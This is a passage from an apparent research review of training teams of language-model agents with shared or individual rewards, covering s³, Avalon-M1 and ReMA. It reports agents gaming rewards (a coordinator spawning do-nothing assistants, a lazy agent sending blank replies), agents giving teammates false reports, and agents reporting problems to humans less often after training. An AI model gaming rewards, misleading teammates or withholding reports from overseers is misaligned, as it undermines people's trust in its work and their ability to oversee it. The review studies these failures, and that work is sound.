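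The agents don't seem to have planned to stay silent. Their reasoning mentioned rewards in about 1% of turns, and silent agents planned to send their number in 47% of turns. Many spent a long time thinking first, then received notice of a teammate's message and read it instead of sending their number. Among agents interrupted this way during their first turn, 54% never sent anything, compared with 16% of the others. All the agents were told in the same prompt that they shared the reward, so the agents with individual rewards learned to stay silent even though their instructions gave them a reason to send their numbers.

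With the shared reward, agents learned to send their number before a notice could interrupt them. Their typical first thought shrank from at least 700 words to 65. By the end, in about 80% of teams, each agent sent a single message to everyone. In 71% of the remaining failures, an agent received all four numbers but wrote one down wrong.

The trained agents also did better than the comparison groups in teams of eight and twelve, but all methods did poorly in teams of sixteen. Larger teams need more reliable messages. If each teammate's number reaches a given agent with probability 0.95, that agent has all the numbers 86% of the time in a team of four, but only 46% of the time in a team of sixteen.

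### Why individual rewards worked in the maze

Messages helped in the maze because every agent saw the doors in the same order and tended to try the first one. Without messages, teammates often searched the same branch and missed exits behind the third door. Agents that could communicate announced which branch they were taking and reported when they had searched it.

Jha and colleagues explain that individual rewards worked here because any agent can reach the exit alone, and reports from teammates help it do so. But the attempt ended when the first agent reached the exit, and only that agent earned an individual reward. Telling a teammate that a branch is empty could therefore help that teammate reach the exit first. An agent benefits from announcing a branch because this may keep others out, but it has no obvious private benefit from honestly reporting an empty one.

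How training began may explain more. In the maze, the researchers first had the agents copy scripted searches that included these announcements and reports. Teams succeeded 85% of the time before reinforcement learning, which added only 5 or 6 percentage points with either reward. In the number task, the agents started without demonstrations and succeeded less than 2% of the time. The maze result therefore shows that agents with individual rewards kept communicating after they had learned how, but it doesn't show that they would have learned to communicate on their own. Without demonstrations, even teams with the shared reward reached only 14%, and the researchers didn't try individual rewards from that starting point.

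The researchers also trained each version only once. The difference of 81 percentage points in the number task is far too large to come from the choice of test problems, but models trained with individual rewards might have learned to share in a second run. In the maze, the six tests are consistent with an advantage of up to about 5 points for individual rewards or 3 for the shared reward. This range doesn't account for differences between training runs.

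### Avalon-M1

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) applied a team-level advantage to a much larger model, with 120 billion parameters, and to longer tasks. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others, giving each a role. The copies share files and a message board, and can read each other's full record of work. The researchers compare 16 attempts at each task by adding up all members' rewards in each attempt, and give every token in an attempt the same advantage. They do not estimate each agent's contribution.

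Training covered 147 environments, including software projects, financial simulations and mathematical proofs. The time limit for each attempt rose from two hours to just over five. This limit gave agents a reason to work in parallel, since teams earned more reward if they finished more work in time. The researchers also penalized teams for hiring fewer agents than their budget allowed, which means the task rewards were not the only reason the model learned to use large teams.

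The researchers also had to guard against over-caution. In an environment where actions can lose reward, suppose three teams earn −2, −1 and 0, the last by doing nothing. The average is −1, so the inactive team gets the highest advantage. In several such environments, they therefore left attempts that earned no rewards out of training.

After training, teams with up to eight hires did better than a single copy of the model on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Across all 16, they scored an average of 3.6 percentage points higher. The table shows some of the largest gains and one of the losses. It also includes results for a single agent that had to write as much as the team, and for eight independent agents, with another copy of the model choosing the best of their answers.

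| Benchmark | One agent | Team | One agent writing as much | Eight independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs (IMO-ProofBench-Advanced) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Searching for answers (BrowseComp-Internal) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

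Much of the teams' gain over a single agent came from additional computation. On the benchmarks where teams did better, a single agent allowed to write as much as the team achieved about four fifths of the improvement. The team had a clearer advantage in speed, reaching similar average scores in about a third of the time by the researchers' standardized measure.

The study doesn't show how much the shared reward contributed to these gains, because it included no comparable model trained only as a single agent and no version with individual rewards. Agents planned or offered to help a teammate in about 10% of team attempts early in training and close to 60% near the end. A shared reward gives agents a reason to help, but the time limit and the model's improving skill may also have contributed to the increase.

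### Cooperation outside the training tasks

Zarov and colleagues then tested whether agents trained on a collective reward also cooperated in games they had not practiced. They ran 30 trials at each of ten points in training, starting after 50 of the 200 steps.

In a public goods game, agents decide how much of their money to put into a fund that benefits everyone. Without punishment, they contributed about half their money at step 50, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 and about half at the end. When agents could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

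Cooperation fell more steadily in a stag hunt. The hunt succeeds only if at least six of eight agents choose the stag, while an agent that chooses the hare gets a smaller, certain reward. The share of agents choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%. Their reasoning referred more often to the safety of the hare, but not to self-interest. As a rough guide, if each of the other seven agents independently chooses the stag 56% of the time, at least five of them do so in only about a third of rounds. Choosing the stag is then better on average only if it is worth more than about three times as much as the hare. As in the penalty game, a cautious choice can be right for one agent and still leave the group worse off.

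In a game with two teams, agents at first spent 56% of their budget on harming the other team. That share fell to about 2%, then rose to 10–12%. Most of what they stopped spending on harm went to themselves and their own team. No more than 1% ever went to a fund for both teams, so the drop in hostility did not come with more concern for the other team. In a fishing game, by contrast, agents asked for close to the sustainable amount at every stage, and the fish never ran out.

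A fifth game put eight agents in a shelter with too little air, where two had to leave to save the other six. Unnecessary departures became rarer with training. But at the last stage, 2 of 30 groups couldn't agree on who should leave, and everyone still inside ran out of air.

These results don't show that the collective reward caused the changes. There was only one trained model, and it wasn't compared with a model trained on individual rewards or with one tested before reinforcement learning began. The agents also followed new payoffs described in each game, so choosing the hare when others seemed unreliable doesn't mean they had failed to learn from the shared reward.

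In separate safety tests, agents almost always refused to take part in harmful acts at every stage of training. However, they became less likely to report problems to humans in two of three scenarios, and in the third, reporting declined and then recovered. The researchers suggest that reporting fell because training never rewarded agents for reporting to anyone outside the team, but they did not isolate the cause.

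### Training the coordinator or estimating contributions

Another way to avoid dividing credit is to train only one agent. Kimi K2.5's developers trained a coordinator to assign work to frozen copies of a model. According to Zarov and colleagues, the developers did this because it was unclear which agent deserved credit and because training the agents together was unstable. The coordinator can learn to give each copy a suitable task, but a copy that reports badly or duplicates work doesn't learn to stop.

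A coordinator can also exploit a simple bonus for parallel work by creating assistants that do nothing useful, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of this research. Kimi's reward therefore combines such a bonus with terms for the result and for finishing.

Other methods calculate an advantage separately for each agent or turn, or estimate how the team would have done without an agent. Under the second approach, which resembles difference rewards, each agent in s³'s number task would receive full credit for a success, because the team needs every member's number to succeed. Measuring contributions directly for one of Avalon-M1's teams could take eight more attempts, each leaving out a different hired agent, and an attempt could last hours. Estimates take less time but can be wrong.

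### Lazy agents in pairs of models

Some teams need a better way to divide credit. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines ReMA, a system in which two agents take turns solving a problem. One plans and checks the work, and the other is supposed to carry out the steps. Both learn from a reward for the final answer. After training, the second agent often sent blank replies or repeated what the first had written.

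The researchers measured this by hiding one agent's contribution from the model and checking how much the model's predictions for the next turn changed. Both agents had considerable influence before training. After training, the second agent had much less, and accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. Instructions against trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6%, but the second agent still had less influence than before training.

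Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides the update from each attempt by the number of turns in that attempt. If one successful attempt takes two turns and another takes four, both with an advantage of +1, each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the short attempt and 1/4 in the long one. If a blank reply leads to a short successful attempt, training therefore reinforces it more strongly than a useful reply in a long one.

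The researchers also write that a short attempt is penalized less when both attempts fail, but their formula penalizes it more, with a weight of −1/2 for the short attempt and −1/4 for the long one. If short and long attempts succeed equally often, the two effects cancel on average. Dividing by turns therefore encourages blank replies only when short attempts do better than the group's average, for example because the first agent can solve easy problems quickly without help. In the researchers' tests, removing the division reduced laziness but did not eliminate it.

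Their full method also gives each turn credit for its estimated influence on the next one, averaging the estimates over turns that express similar ideas in different attempts. This makes a blank reply less attractive, but a confident mistake can change a teammate's next step as much as a correct result does. The method therefore still includes a reward for the final answer, and it rewards the second agent for discarding its earlier work when starting again helps.

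The s³ number task shows that a shared reward doesn't always produce lazy agents. The team fails if one member withholds its number, so idleness immediately lowers the reward. In ReMA, however, the first agent can often do all the work, and the team's result is then weak evidence of whether the second agent helped.

### Misleading a teammate

The rewards in s³, Avalon-M1 and the method of Zhang and colleagues don't directly penalize an agent for harming a teammate. Avalon-M1 penalizes faulty tool calls and hiring too few agents, but not giving a teammate wrong information or undoing its work. Such harm affects training only if it changes the team's result.

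False reports in the s³ maze show how weak this effect can be. Agents sometimes told their teammates that a branch was empty when the exit was inside. Teams in which an agent read such a report about the exit's branch succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for other teams. Over training with the shared reward, the share of teams in which an agent read any false report of an empty branch fell only from 12% to 10%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The agents had already learned to report truthfully by imitating demonstrations in smaller mazes, and most of their reports were true, so they saw few examples of the harm false reports cause while training with the reward.

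A program could check each report against the maze and penalize false ones, but a large penalty could discourage agents from reporting. When an agent had seen at most half of a branch, its report that the branch was empty was wrong 13% of the time. Suppose a correct report of this kind raises the agent's reward by v, and the only loss from a false one is a penalty of f. Reporting then changes the agent's expected reward by 0.87v − 0.13f, so if f exceeds about 6.7v, the agent would do better to stay silent. It could also search the rest of the branch before reporting, but if early penalties teach it not to report, it might never learn to search first, just as untrained Pommerman agents stop placing bombs before they learn to take cover.
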